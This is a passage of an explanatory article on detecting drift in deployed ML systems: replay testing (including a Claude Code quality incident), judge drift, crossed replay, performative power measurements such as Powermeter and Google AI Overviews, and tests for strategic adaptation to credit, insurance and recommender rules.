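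Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode with its programming assistant, Claude Code, in spring 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. That line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

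The underlying API was unaffected throughout, so a nightly rerun of stored inputs through it would have found nothing, even though users of the product were getting worse answers. Rerunning the inputs through Claude Code could have caught the lower effort setting and the new prompt line, but probably not the deletion bug, unless a test session sat idle for an hour. So the stored inputs have to go through the whole product, and some of them should be long sessions with pauses.

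Both accounts are the company's own, but there is some outside evidence for the 2026 episode. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching first to editing first. The symptoms she reported closely matched Anthropic's account, although logs of real work can't by themselves rule out a change in the work.

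### Stale inputs, drifting judges and recognised tests

Stored inputs go out of date. A set from two years ago may contain nothing like the requests users send now, and a model can change on those requests while its answers to the stored inputs stay the same. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of inputs and a fresh one.

Teams often have a second language model, the *judge*, score the answers, and the judge can change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment in which a fixed version of GPT-4o acted as the judge. The main score averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the protocol and version name were the same, and called an unannounced model update the only plausible explanation. That may be right,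 but eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the scoring code, such as a failure to read a new answer format.

A team can test the judge by having it score the stored reference outputs again. If it approved 80% of them in spring and approves 74% now, it has become stricter by six percentage points. The team can then score the old and new outputs with the same judge on the same day.

A provider might also recognise the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot unusual queries and send only those to the model it claims to serve. Using test inputs that resemble ordinary traffic helps prevent this. Even with an honest provider, the stored inputs could enter the training data, and the new model could then do better on them than on other inputs. Using inputs the team has never sent before helps avoid this problem.

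### Crossed replay

When both the model and the inputs have changed, the team can run each model on each set of inputs. Suppose a writing assistant flagged 10% of requests as unsafe on the reference date and flags 16% today. *Crossed replay* gives four flag rates:

| | Old inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 13% |
| New model | 12% | 16% |

The six-point rise then has three parts:

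- inputs: 13 − 10 = 3 points;
- model: 12 − 10 = 2 points;
- interaction: 16 − 13 − 12 + 10 = 1 point.

The *interaction* is the part of the rise that occurs only when both the model and the requests have changed. For example, suppose health questions grew from 20% to 30% of requests. Both models flag 4% of other requests, but the old model flags 34% of health questions and the new one flags 44%. These figures produce the four rates in the table. The new model's extra strictness on health questions adds two points to the overall rate for the old requests and three points for the new ones. The interaction is the one-point difference.

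Measuring a small interaction takes a lot of data. With 1,000 inputs in each set, its standard error is at least 0.7 points, so a one-point result could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each set, the standard error can be as low as 0.2 points.

Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If the new model stops flagging 5% of the old inputs and starts flagging another 7%, the flagging rate rises by only two points, although 12% of the decisions differ. *RADE* therefore recommends counting the requests whose outcome changed and inspecting them. This count misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same.

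The method needs a working copy of the old system, including its prompt, index and filters. Without one, the team can't obtain the 13% figure. It can still attribute two points to the model by running the new model on the old inputs, but it can't separate the effect of the inputs from the interaction in the other four points.

An update often changes several components at once, and monitoring each one separately may not reveal the cause. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* shows this with two alarms. Under one fault, both alarms sound together half the time and are otherwise silent. Under another, exactly one alarm sounds each time, and either is equally likely. Each alarm sounds half the time in both cases, so only the joint record distinguishes the faults. The paper suggests replaying each update with and without the other. The number of replays grows quickly with the number of components,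 since five components with an old and a new version each give 32 combinations.

Even a complete replay shows only that the inputs changed, not whether the system changed them. In the example, a flu season may have brought more health questions, the assistant's earlier answers may have encouraged people to ask more such questions, or users may have adapted their prompts to the new model. Each of these causes would produce the same four percentages.

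## Measuring how far a system can move its users

When requests or viewing habits have changed, engineers can ask how much of the change their system could have caused. A recommender that hardly affects what people watch can't explain a ten-point rise in cooking videos. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a way to measure how much a platform can affect its users. The measure was developed for competition policy, because regulators struggle to judge a platform's power when its service is free and its market has no clear boundaries. It is also useful for studying drift, because it can put an upper bound on how much of an observed change the platform could have caused.

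### The definition and its choices

*Performative power* is the largest average change in participants that a platform could cause by switching from its current action to another one in a stated set:

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the population and |U| is its size. For each participant u, z(u) is their data under the platform's current action, and z_f(u) is the data they would have produced if the platform had taken action f instead. dist measures how far apart the two are, and E is the expected value. The supremum, sup, is the largest value over the set of actions F (or, if no action reaches a largest value, the upper limit the values approach).

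Suppose half the viewers of the video service spend 40% of their time on cooking and the other half spend none, so the overall share is 20%. The service could remove cooking from the home page, which would bring the first half down to 20% and leave the others at zero, an average change of 10 points. Or it could show everyone the same row of videos, which would bring the first half down to 25% and the others up to 15%. The average change would then be 15 points, so P is 15 points, even though the overall share would still be 20%. The overall share can never change by more than the average individual change, but it can change by less because individual changes can cancel out.

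An investigator has to make several choices before P means anything:

- **Population.** The participants could be viewers or the people who make the videos. A new ranking rule might barely affect what viewers watch but lead creators to make longer videos.
- **Actions.** F might contain only small changes to ranking scores, or it might include removing the recommender altogether.
- **Outcome.** The data z could be minutes of cooking watched, clicks on the top item, or the length of a creator's videos.
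- **Distance.** For a study of the burden on creators, the distance could be what it costs them to change a video. For a study of harm to viewers, it should reflect that harm.
- **Time horizon.** The formula has no symbol for time, but the effect of an action after an hour may be very different from its effect after a year.

In return, the investigator needs only the outcomes, not a theory of why people respond as they do or any knowledge of what the firm wants.

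### What the theory implies

Low power means that an operator has little to gain from steering its users. Let θ_SL be the model that best fits data collected under some earlier model, and θ_PO the model with the lowest error on the data that its own deployment produces. Hardt and colleagues prove that

Risk(θ_SL, D(θ_SL)) ≤ Risk(θ_PO, D(θ_PO)) + 4LP,

where L is the most that the error can change per unit of change in someone's data, and F contains every model the firm could deploy. For the forecast of how many viewers finish a cooking video, with squared error, L is at most 1. If no model could change more than 1% of the completions, P is 0.01, and even perfect steering would lower the error by at most 0.04 compared with ordinary fitting. If models could change 30% of them, the formula allows a gain of 1.2, which is more than the largest possible error and so rules out nothing.

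To see how power depends on competition, Hardt and colleagues use a model of strategic adaptation, in which people change their features to get a better decision. Suppose a recommendation is worth ten hours of work to a video creator, and a rival site offers her the equivalent of six. She will spend at most four hours reshaping a video to suit the recommender. In general,

P ≤ 2C × (value of the service − value of the best alternative),

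where C is the largest change that a participant can make per unit of cost. If the distance is itself in hours of work, C is 1 and the limit is eight hours. The factor of two is there because the current rule may already have led the creator to do four hours' work in one direction, and a new rule could lead her to do four hours' work in another.

A monopoly can have a lot of power, but only if people would lose something by leaving. In this model, a firm is most powerful when it can set a separate rule for each person, because it can then push each of them until leaving becomes the better option.

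Competition can remove this power completely. When two firms offer perfect substitutes and people always pick the better deal, each firm ends up with the lowest acceptance threshold it can set without losing money, because if it demanded more, everyone would go to its rival. Neither firm can then move anyone, so P is zero. This result holds only in equilibrium and only for actions that don't lose money. Real video services also aren't perfect substitutes, since they differ in what they offer and leaving one means losing a viewing history.

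An industry can have influence even when each firm in it has zero power. In another of the paper's models, people spread themselves evenly over several similar firms. With ten firms, each has a tenth of a monopoly's power, but all ten would have the full power if they changed their models together. An operator that compares the world with and without its own system will count its rivals' influence as environmental drift. Ten similar recommenders could together create a national taste for cooking videos, and each operator could correctly report that it had caused very little of it.

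### Estimates from display position

P is the largest effect of any action in the set F, so the measured effect of any one of them is a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues therefore draw on existing studies of how position on a page affects clicks. A platform typically gives each item a score and shows the highest-scoring ones first. Small changes to the scores are enough to swap the top two items for every viewer. If F includes such changes, P is at least the average effect of the swap on clicks for the item that was first.

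The argument assumes *no interference*, meaning that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another clicks on. Studies of position usually change the page for one person at a time, whereas P concerns a change for everyone. The assumption seems reasonable for search results over a few minutes, since people don't normally see each other's clicks. It seems less reasonable for videos that friends discuss.

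Their example comes from search advertising. The marketing researchers Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam had compared ads whose auction scores fell just above and just below the cutoff for the top slot, where the ads are otherwise much alike. The top slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing than the second slot, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's average of 0.02326. The bound, P ≥ 0.0048, is small in absolute terms because most people never click on an ad.

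### The Powermeter experiment

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power directly, without help from the platforms. They wrote a Chrome extension called Powermeter and recruited 85 people, personally or by email, who installed it. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension collected about 57,000 clicks on Google and Bing results pages, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning.

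Whenever a participant searched, the extension hid the page while it loaded, picked an arrangement at random, applied it and revealed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too brief a delay to notice. If someone reloaded the page or repeated the search, they got the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click, but not the search terms or the sites people visited. The researchers discarded each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently while they still had the study in mind.

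Powermeter could only hide or reorder what Google had sent. To measure the effect of adding ads and shopping boxes (panels of products with pictures), the researchers therefore hid them at random and used the page without them as the baseline.

| Change to the Google page | Result affected | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Swap first and second results | First | 44% |
| Swap first and third results | First | More than 50% |
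| Swap second and third results | Second | 39% |
| Add shopping box | First | 23% |
| Add ads and shopping box | First | 44% |
| Swap first and second, add shopping box | First | 53% |
| Swap first and second, add ads and shopping box | First | 66% |

In the first row, moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a loss of about 44%. The paper's introduction gives the loss as 42%. The European Commission had reported a similar loss for a drop of two places in the UK, which is some reassurance given that Powermeter's participants were a small and unrepresentative group.

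The 66% figure is less certain because it comes from searches where Google would have shown a shopping box. These made up only 3.2% of the events, perhaps 1,500 clicks divided among several arrangements. The effect looked larger on Bing than on Google, but the study included only about 600 Bing searches, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise caution about this difference.

In every arrangement they tried, the result they put first got the most clicks on average. An engineer who looked only at the click log would have found it hard to fault any of these rankings, since each was close to performatively stable. Google's own order seemed to reflect relevance better than the others, because its top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there.

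### The Google Shopping case

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service. Google had moved rival services down its search results, often by several places, and put its own in prominent boxes. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's appeal in 2024 (*The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*). During the investigation, the Commission ran an experiment on Bing but had to stop after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small for this reason.

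They chose arrangements that resembled a mild version of Google's conduct, then worked through what their figures could mean for a rival shopping site. Suppose 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. Suppose also that the loss of clicks averages 0.8 × 66%, or about 53%, to allow for a smaller effect in second place. Google could then redirect

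0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 ≈ 30%

of the site's traffic. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this a thought experiment. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% and the discount for second place are assumptions, so the result isn't an estimate of what any particular site lost. What the calculation does show is that a large effect on the page matters little if few visitors come through it. The same applies to a recommender that strongly affects clicks on the home page when most viewing starts elsewhere.

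### Newer measurements

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used the same kind of extension to study the AI-written summaries that Google places on many results pages. They don't use the term performative power, but their result is a lower bound on it for a set of actions that includes removing the summaries. Over two weeks, 396 people in the United States saw Google as usual, while the extension removed the summaries for another 374. The two groups made 70,132 searches.

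On searches where Google had a summary to show, people clicked on an average of 0.38 outside links per search with the summary and 0.61 without it, so the summaries cut these clicks by 38%. In a later account, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. On other searches the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension changed only the summaries. Only summaries at the top of the page had an effect. This fits the Powermeter results, but Google decides where each summary goes, so searches with summaries at the top may also have been different kinds of searches from those with summaries lower down.

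The size of the effect depends on which searches are counted. Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches. If they had no effect on the other searches, they reduced outside clicks across all searches by about 0.1 per search, or roughly 16%. From the same experiment, an investigator could correctly report either this figure or the 38% reduction on searches where summaries appeared.

The experiment on X described earlier gives a similar bound of 3.7 percentage points if the outcome is whether someone follows conservative accounts.

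All of these outside measurements cover a narrow range of actions. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) contrasts experiments that platforms run themselves, which keep the ability to experiment inside the company, with independent ones, which are limited to what the public interface allows. An extension can reorder ten search results, but it can't retrain the system that chose them. The platform could therefore be able to move its users much further than an outsider can test.

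### Putting a limit on the system's share of drift

Suppose the video service launched its recommender just after the reference date, and cooking then rose from 20% to 30% of watch time. Suppose also that all viewers watch for the same total time. Comparing the shares before and after the launch can't show how much of the rise it caused, because nobody has observed today's share without the recommender. But if the actions in F include never launching it, P is an upper bound on the launch's effect. If P is 7 percentage points, the recommender caused at most 7 points of the 10-point rise, and at least 3 came from elsewhere, such as a television contest or a fault in the logging.

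The recommender may have added the full 7 points, added nothing, or even held cooking back by 7 points, in which case other causes added 17. A limit of 7 therefore rules out the recommender as the cause of the whole rise, but doesn't establish that it caused any of it.

The action also has to be "never launch", not "switch off today", because viewers who have already formed a habit might keep watching cooking videos after the recommender is gone. A test that switched it off would then show almost no effect. The X experiment gave some evidence of this.

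P also measures distances only from the current system. Suppose engineers replaced the recommender last month and want to know how far the old one had moved viewers compared with having none. The old recommender and no recommender might produce shares 7 points from today's, but in opposite directions. They would then differ by 14 points, more than the entire rise. Hardt and colleagues prove that, in general, two actions in the set can produce data up to 2P apart.

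### Why experiments give the wrong kind of bound

The argument above needs an upper bound on power, but experiments provide lower bounds. If engineers try three versions of the home page and the largest effect is 4 points, then P is at least 4, but an untried version might move the share by 12 points. A competition authority wants a lower bound because it has to show that a platform is powerful. Someone who wants to clear a recommender of responsibility for drift has to show that its power is small, and finding small effects in a few experiments doesn't establish that.

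Short experiments also underestimate effects that build up over time. In the cooking equation with a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, showing a viewer ten extra cooking videos every week adds 4 minutes of viewing in the first week. It adds 6.8 minutes in the second week, because some of the first week's interest remains. The effect eventually levels off at about 13.3 minutes, so a one-week test would measure less than a third of it.

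Powermeter is even less suited to finding slow effects because it chose a new arrangement for every search. The same person could see the normal order and then a swapped order a minute later. If months of Google's rankings had taught people to trust whatever comes first, that trust would have affected every arrangement, so comparing them would not have revealed how it arose. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that one search's arrangement doesn't affect the next search. This is sensible for measuring immediate clicks, but it excludes the kind of influence that causes lasting drift. Agarwal and Sen kept each person in one group for two weeks, which is better, but that is still a short time for a habit to form.

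Chance also affects the 3.7-point estimate of the effect measured on X, so a suitable upper limit would be about 7.0 points, the top of the confidence interval.

### Assumptions that give an upper limit

To get from tested actions to untested ones, an analyst has to assume something about how sharply users respond. The sensitivity ε, introduced earlier, does this. Suppose one weight in the recommender controls how strongly the home page follows a viewer's predicted interests, with zero meaning no recommendations at all, and suppose the weight is now 0.35. Engineers won't risk zero, but they test 0.15 on some viewers for long enough that the effect stops growing. The cooking share among those viewers is 4 points lower than among the others. If ε is 0.2, going the remaining 0.15 to zero could change the share by at most

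0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03,

or 3 points. The total effect of the recommender is then at most 4 + 3 = 7 points. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same step for prediction error, where it lets an operator rule out some bad models without ever deploying them.

The bound of 7 points depends on ε, and the experiment gives only a minimum for it. The test changed the weight by 0.2 and the share by 0.04, so ε is at least 0.2. It would be larger if viewers responded more sharply near zero, as they might if the last few recommendations introduced people to cooking. With ε = 0.4, the limit would be 4 + 6 = 10 points, and the recommender could account for the whole rise. We can therefore rely on the bound of 7 only to the extent that we have reason to think the response is no steeper in the untested range.

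The log can sometimes be used to limit the possible effect of recommendations without an experiment. Suppose it records where each view began, and only 7% of watch time began with a recommendation. If viewers would otherwise have spent that time on other videos, removing every recommendation could change the cooking share by at most 7 points. This assumes that recommended videos don't affect later searches, so the limit applies to the immediate effect of recommendations but not to their effect on viewers' habits. Other researchers try to estimate how steerable users are from their repeated interactions with a platform, which requires different assumptions.

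For strategic adaptation, the limit based on people's costs covers every decision rule, including ones the firm has never tried. But it assumes that people know the rule and never spend more on satisfying it than they stand to gain. That might roughly describe a creator who edits videos so that a recommender will promote them, but not a viewer who gradually comes to like cooking programmes, because the viewer never weighed costs against gains.

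If effects accumulate slowly, the analyst needs a longer test or an assumption about how long interest lasts. In the cooking equation, the final effect of a constant push is the first week's effect divided by 1 − a. An analyst who is confident that a is no more than 0.7 can therefore multiply a one-week result by about 3.3 to get an upper bound on the final effect. The analyst can't get that limit on a from ordinary logs, because they don't separate a from b. If viewers share videos with friends, the effect on the whole population may also exceed the effect on a small test group, and a longer test won't correct for this.

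### Who chooses the actions?

A critic could object that P depends entirely on which actions the investigator puts in the set. Almost any video service looks powerful if the set includes a home page that shows nothing but cooking, and harmless if the set includes only tiny changes to the ranking. Hardt and colleagues leave open how best to choose the set for a given market, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues accept that the choice is up to the investigator and requires a good knowledge of the field.

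The best reply is that the research question usually determines which actions belong in the set. In the Google Shopping case, the Commission had already described the conduct it objected to, and the researchers tested milder versions of it. A study of drift compares the system that ran with the one that would have run in its place, so it can ignore what the recommender could do if its owners decided to promote cooking above everything else. If the set contains only that one alternative system, P is the average effect of switching to it, and the problem of untried actions disappears if someone can test the switch.

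I think that answers most of the objection, but not all of it.

"No recommender" could mean a list of the newest videos, a list of the most popular ones, or an empty page with a search box. Cooking might take 23% of watch time with the newest videos and 28% with the most popular ones. If it takes 30% with the recommender, the recommender would be responsible for 7 points of the rise by the first comparison and only 2 by the second. Each figure would be correct for its own comparison, so an operator who reports one has to name the alternative used.

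## Detecting people who adapt to a decision rule

Strategic adaptation is a form of model-induced drift in which people change their behaviour to get a particular decision, as when a borrower pays off a credit card just before applying for a loan. It is often easier to recognise than a slow change in habits, because these people have a reason to change the features that affect the decision by just enough to get it, and then stop.

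### The published rule and the response

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Each person with features x then chooses the features y that maximise

f(y) − c(x, y),

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person adapts only if the cheapest way to get accepted costs less than 2. Everyone else stays put. Brückner and Scheffer had studied a similar game in 2011, with spam filters as the application.

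The number of books in a family's home, for example, correlates with how well the children do at school. If a school used that number to decide admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads, and the number would then be a poor predictor of how well their children would do.

### An approval cutoff at 600

Suppose 12,000 people apply to a bank for a loan each month, with credit scores spread evenly from 300 to 900. The bank approves everyone who scores at least 600, which is half of them. It then publishes the cutoff, and applicants discover that they can raise their scores by up to 50 points, perhaps by moving debts between accounts, and that a loan is worth the effort. People with scores from 550 to 599 raise them just enough to reach 600. The approval rate rises by 50/600, or 8.3 percentage points, to 58.3%.

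Now suppose nobody adapts, but the credit bureau starts counting rent payments and everyone's score rises by 50 points. Scores then run from 350 to 950, and the share above the cutoff is 350/600, which is also 58.3%.

| Score | Reference | People buy points | All scores rise by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300–349 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 350–549 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 550–599 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
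| 600–649 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 650–899 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 900–949 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 6,000 (50%) | 7,000 (58.3%) | 7,000 (58.3%) |

The shape of the score distribution can show whether applicants bought points to reach the cutoff or all scores rose together, which the approval rate can't show. A ten-point band normally holds 200 applicants. When people buy points to reach a cutoff of 600, the band from 600 to 609 holds 1,200 applicants, and nobody scores between 550 and 599. When all scores rise together, there is no pile-up above the cutoff and no gap below it.

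A bank that expects people to buy points can raise the cutoff to 650. Only people who originally scored at least 600 can now reach it, so approvals return to 50%. A monitor of the approval rate would detect no drift, although 1,000 people a month now buy points to get loans they used to get without buying any. The pile-up of scores, now at 650, would still show that people are buying points.

This remedy is easy with a single score, and *Strategic Classification* gives efficient methods for some other kinds of cost. However, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally best rule is hard to compute in general, under a standard kind of complexity-theory assumption.

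### Testing for a pile-up

A *density test* compares the number of people just above a cutoff with the number just below. Economists use it to check regression discontinuity studies, which estimate a decision's effect by comparing people on either side of a cutoff. If nobody aims for the cutoff, the two counts should be close. A sloping distribution can also make them differ, so analysts usually fit a smooth curve on each side and test for a jump at the cutoff.

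The test can detect adaptation that hardly affects the approval rate. Suppose only 10% of the 1,000 people within reach buy points. The band from 600 to 609 then holds 300 people, and the band from 590 to 599 holds 180. If these 480 people were equally likely to fall in either band, the upper band would hold about 240, with a standard deviation of about 11, so 300 is more than five standard deviations above the expected count. The approval rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points, which is less than twice its standard error.

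A jump can also appear when nobody has changed their score. If 1,714 of the 6,000 people below 600 hear about the cutoff and stop applying, the approval rate again reaches 58.3% and the counts below the cutoff drop sharply, but the band just above it still has its usual 200 people. The analyst should therefore compare each band with the reference distribution as well as with its neighbour.

Scores may also pile up at 600 for reasons unrelated to the bank. Another lender might use the same cutoff, or people might aim for 600 because it is a round number. The old data will show whether the pile-up already existed on the reference date. If it appeared later, the bank can move its cutoff to 620 to find out why. A pile-up that moves to 620 is a response to the bank's rule, whereas one that stays at 600 probably has another cause.

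*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a case from Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that decided who was eligible for a social programme. Camacho and Conover (2011) found that the manipulation that followed corresponded to 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also mention anecdotes of people hiding assets and borrowing and lending children. Since officials knew the rule, some of the false scores may have come from the people filling in the forms. A density test can't distinguish a change in a household from a change in how somebody recorded it.

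### Which features should move

When a rule combines many features, an analyst can predict which of them people will change. Björkegren and colleagues assume that the cost of changing a feature grows with the square of the change. In the simplest version of their model,

change in a feature = its weight in the rule ÷ its cost.

People should therefore move cheap, heavily weighted features most, and in the direction that the rule rewards.

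They tested this in Nairobi with 1,557 people, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. It imitated the apps that lenders in Kenya use to set credit limits. In some weeks, the app paid randomly chosen participants for a single behaviour. An extra US cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, but an extra cent per person called in working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. Participants found it easier to change outgoing messages and calls than incoming ones, and easier to change an average than a more complex measure, such as variation in call length.

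In other weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income. The standard rule added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. With the costs estimated in the experiment, the formula predicts about one extra call and 11 fewer texts a week.

| | Calls made | Texts sent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from weights and costs | +1.1 | −11.3 |
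| Observed, participants saw the rule | +11.8 (standard error 9.1) | −15.7 (15.0) |
| Observed, rule kept secret | −6.6 (9.9) | +14.4 (16.4) |

People who saw the rule changed their behaviour in the rewarded directions, and people who had to guess it changed theirs in the opposite directions. However, all four observed changes are small enough to be due to chance, so this part of the experiment is only suggestive. The single-behaviour weeks give much better evidence that people most change the behaviours that are easiest to change.

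Disclosing the rule also made predictions worse. Across three targets (income, intelligence and phone activity), the typical error of the standard rules was $4.00 when they were secret and $4.93 when participants could see them, a rise of 23%. Rules that relied less on features that were easy to change had an error of $4.31 when disclosed, 8% above the secret standard rules. The features had never predicted income well, explaining only about 2% of its variation, so the losses may differ in size for a credit score that predicts well.

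Few operators could run an experiment like this, but they may be able to rank features in advance by how hard they are for people to change. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how participants would respond. Their answers underestimated the difficulty on average, but the difficulty they implied had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty. An operator could write down such a ranking before looking at any drift, then check whether the heavily weighted features that are easy to change moved most.

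Outside events can also affect features that are easy for people to change. If people switch to a new messaging app, they will send fewer texts whether or not a lender uses text counts in its decisions. The evidence for adaptation is stronger if several features move in the directions the rule rewards while similar features that the rule doesn't use stay the same.

### Gaming and improvement

So far, adapting has changed a person's features without changing the outcome that the features are meant to predict. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call this *gaming*. If adapting also makes the true outcome better, they call it *improvement*. For a rule f, they measure improvement as

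I(f) = E[outcome after people respond to f] − E[outcome before].

Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that favours programmers who contribute to open-source software. Applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing teaches them to program better, the rule has caused improvement. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions show nothing about skill. Contributions and skill are correlated in both cases, so the company can't tell from its hiring data which is true. They prove that any general method for designing rules that cause improvement could also be used to work out which features cause which, so the causal problem can't be avoided.

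Labelling each feature as a cause or a mere sign of the outcome doesn't show whether people who adapt to a rule have improved or only gamed it. Suppose a company looks only at a test score, which reflects skill but doesn't create it. Applicants can learn test tricks or study the subject. If doing both together takes less effort than doing them separately, applicants will do some of each, and their skill will rise even though the rule used only a sign of skill. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) notes that people often change an observed feature by changing something unobserved, which may or may not affect the outcome. For example, a higher exam mark could come from studying or from cheating.

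The bank can get some evidence from repayments. Suppose 90% of borrowers who scored 600 to 609 on the reference date repaid their loans, while people who scored 550 to 599 would have repaid 80% of the time on average. If all 1,000 of the latter buy their way into the band and remain just as risky, its repayment rate becomes

(200 × 90% + 1,000 × 80%) / 1,200 ≈ 82%.

If the people who raised their scores also became as likely to repay as the original borrowers, the repayment rate stays at 90%. Gaming lowers the rate mainly in the score bands where people have clustered, whereas a recession, or a credit bureau that gave everyone 50 extra points, would lower it in many bands.

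A steady repayment rate doesn't prove that adapting made borrowers more reliable. People who take the trouble to raise their scores might have been more reliable to begin with. Björkegren and colleagues note that manipulation can even make predictions more accurate if the people who manipulate are the ones the decision-maker wants. To find out whether adapting had an effect, the bank would have to know how the same people would have repaid if they hadn't adapted.

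When adapting does change the outcome, there may be no pile-up. Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, use a model in which workers decide whether to train for a job. An employer hires everyone whose test score exceeds a cutoff, and a worker trains if

cost of training ≤ wage × (chance of passing if trained − chance if untrained).

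Suppose the wage is $10,000, and 80% of trained workers and 40% of untrained workers pass. Training is then worth $4,000. Raising the cutoff so that only 15% of trained and 2% of untrained workers pass lowers that value to $1,300, so fewer workers will train. Because the test measures skill imperfectly, trained workers still get a wide range of scores, so a density test at the cutoff would find nothing.

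Bracale and colleagues instead deploy several rules and observe what share of people take each action. In the hiring example, the employer uses the share of workers who train under each cutoff to infer how training costs vary among them, then predicts the response to cutoffs it hasn't tried. The employer must know how training affects test scores, and both that effect and training costs must stay the same from one cutoff to the next. If training became cheaper for an unrelated reason when the cutoff changed, the employer would wrongly attribute the extra training to the new cutoff.

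### Insurers that report their own patients

Some rules reward every increase in a feature, so there is no cutoff to test. For example, the US government pays health insurers according to the diagnoses they report for their members, which gives insurers a reason to report extra diagnoses. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) ask in *Who's Gaming the System?* whether the reports alone can identify the insurers that do this most.

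In their model, an insurer whose members have a true diagnosis rate d reports the rate r that maximises

R(r) − λ·c(r − d).

R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ is the insurer's reluctance to exaggerate. If R(r) = r and c is the square of the exaggeration, the insurer reports r = d + 1/(2λ), where d is the true rate. For example, insurer A, with healthy members, a true rate of 5% and λ = 10, reports 10%. Insurer B, with sicker members, a true rate of 12% and λ = 30, reports about 13.7%. B reports the higher rate even though it exaggerates by only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 5 for A.

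An outsider sees the 10% but not the 5%. All of A's diagnoses could be genuine or all could be invented, so the data can't identify its reluctance to cheat and give only a lower bound on λ. Chang and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, the data do identify a ranking of insurers. The analyst estimates what each insurer would report for the same patients. With B's members, A would report 17% compared with B's 13.7%, so A is more willing to exaggerate.

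The method relies on strong assumptions. The records must capture every relevant difference between the insurers' patients, similar patients must appear at each insurer, and all remaining differences in reporting must come from gaming. An insurer whose doctors were unusually good at finding undiagnosed diabetes would wrongly appear to be gaming.

In simulations that met these assumptions, with 20 organisations and large differences between their patients, one version of the causal method put 86% of the five worst offenders among its first seven suspects. A standard method that looks for unusual records found 52%. When the organisations' patients didn't differ, the causal method had no advantage.

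The real-world evidence is much weaker. Private insurers' claims weren't widely available, so Chang and colleagues used records of 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and treated each US state as one organisation. They ranked the states by diabetes diagnoses and compared the ranking with 104 statistics about health care. The highest correlation, 0.29, was with the share of outpatient therapy providers run for profit (p = 0.036). Among 104 comparisons, chance alone would produce about four results that strong. Four of the five highest correlations involved for-profit providers, as the researchers expected, but these statistics probably overlap, and differences in the quality of care could also explain the correlations.

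### Users who train their own feeds

People also adapt to recommenders, usually because they want better recommendations. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people, then analysed data from 657 of them. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, whatever they clicked. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time.

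The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs and the second group 6.4. Average listening time didn't differ significantly. This fits the expected pattern of adaptation, since clicking "like" takes almost no effort while sitting through a song takes time. The researchers also promised half the participants personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average than the other half and skipped more songs within the first five seconds.

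People told about listening time gave fewer likes than people told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention likes. That makes it hard to explain the whole result by participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted, though some may have done so. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of participants said they deliberately tried to influence recommendations on real platforms. Some avoided content they enjoyed because they didn't want too much of it later.

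Likes for cooking videos could rise on a video service because users heard that likes affect recommendations, even if nobody's taste changed. The service could also underestimate the interest of viewers who avoid clicking on cooking videos to keep their feeds varied. Since study participants responded to a description of the algorithm, a false rumour could presumably have the same effect without any change to the model.

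### When the signs disappear

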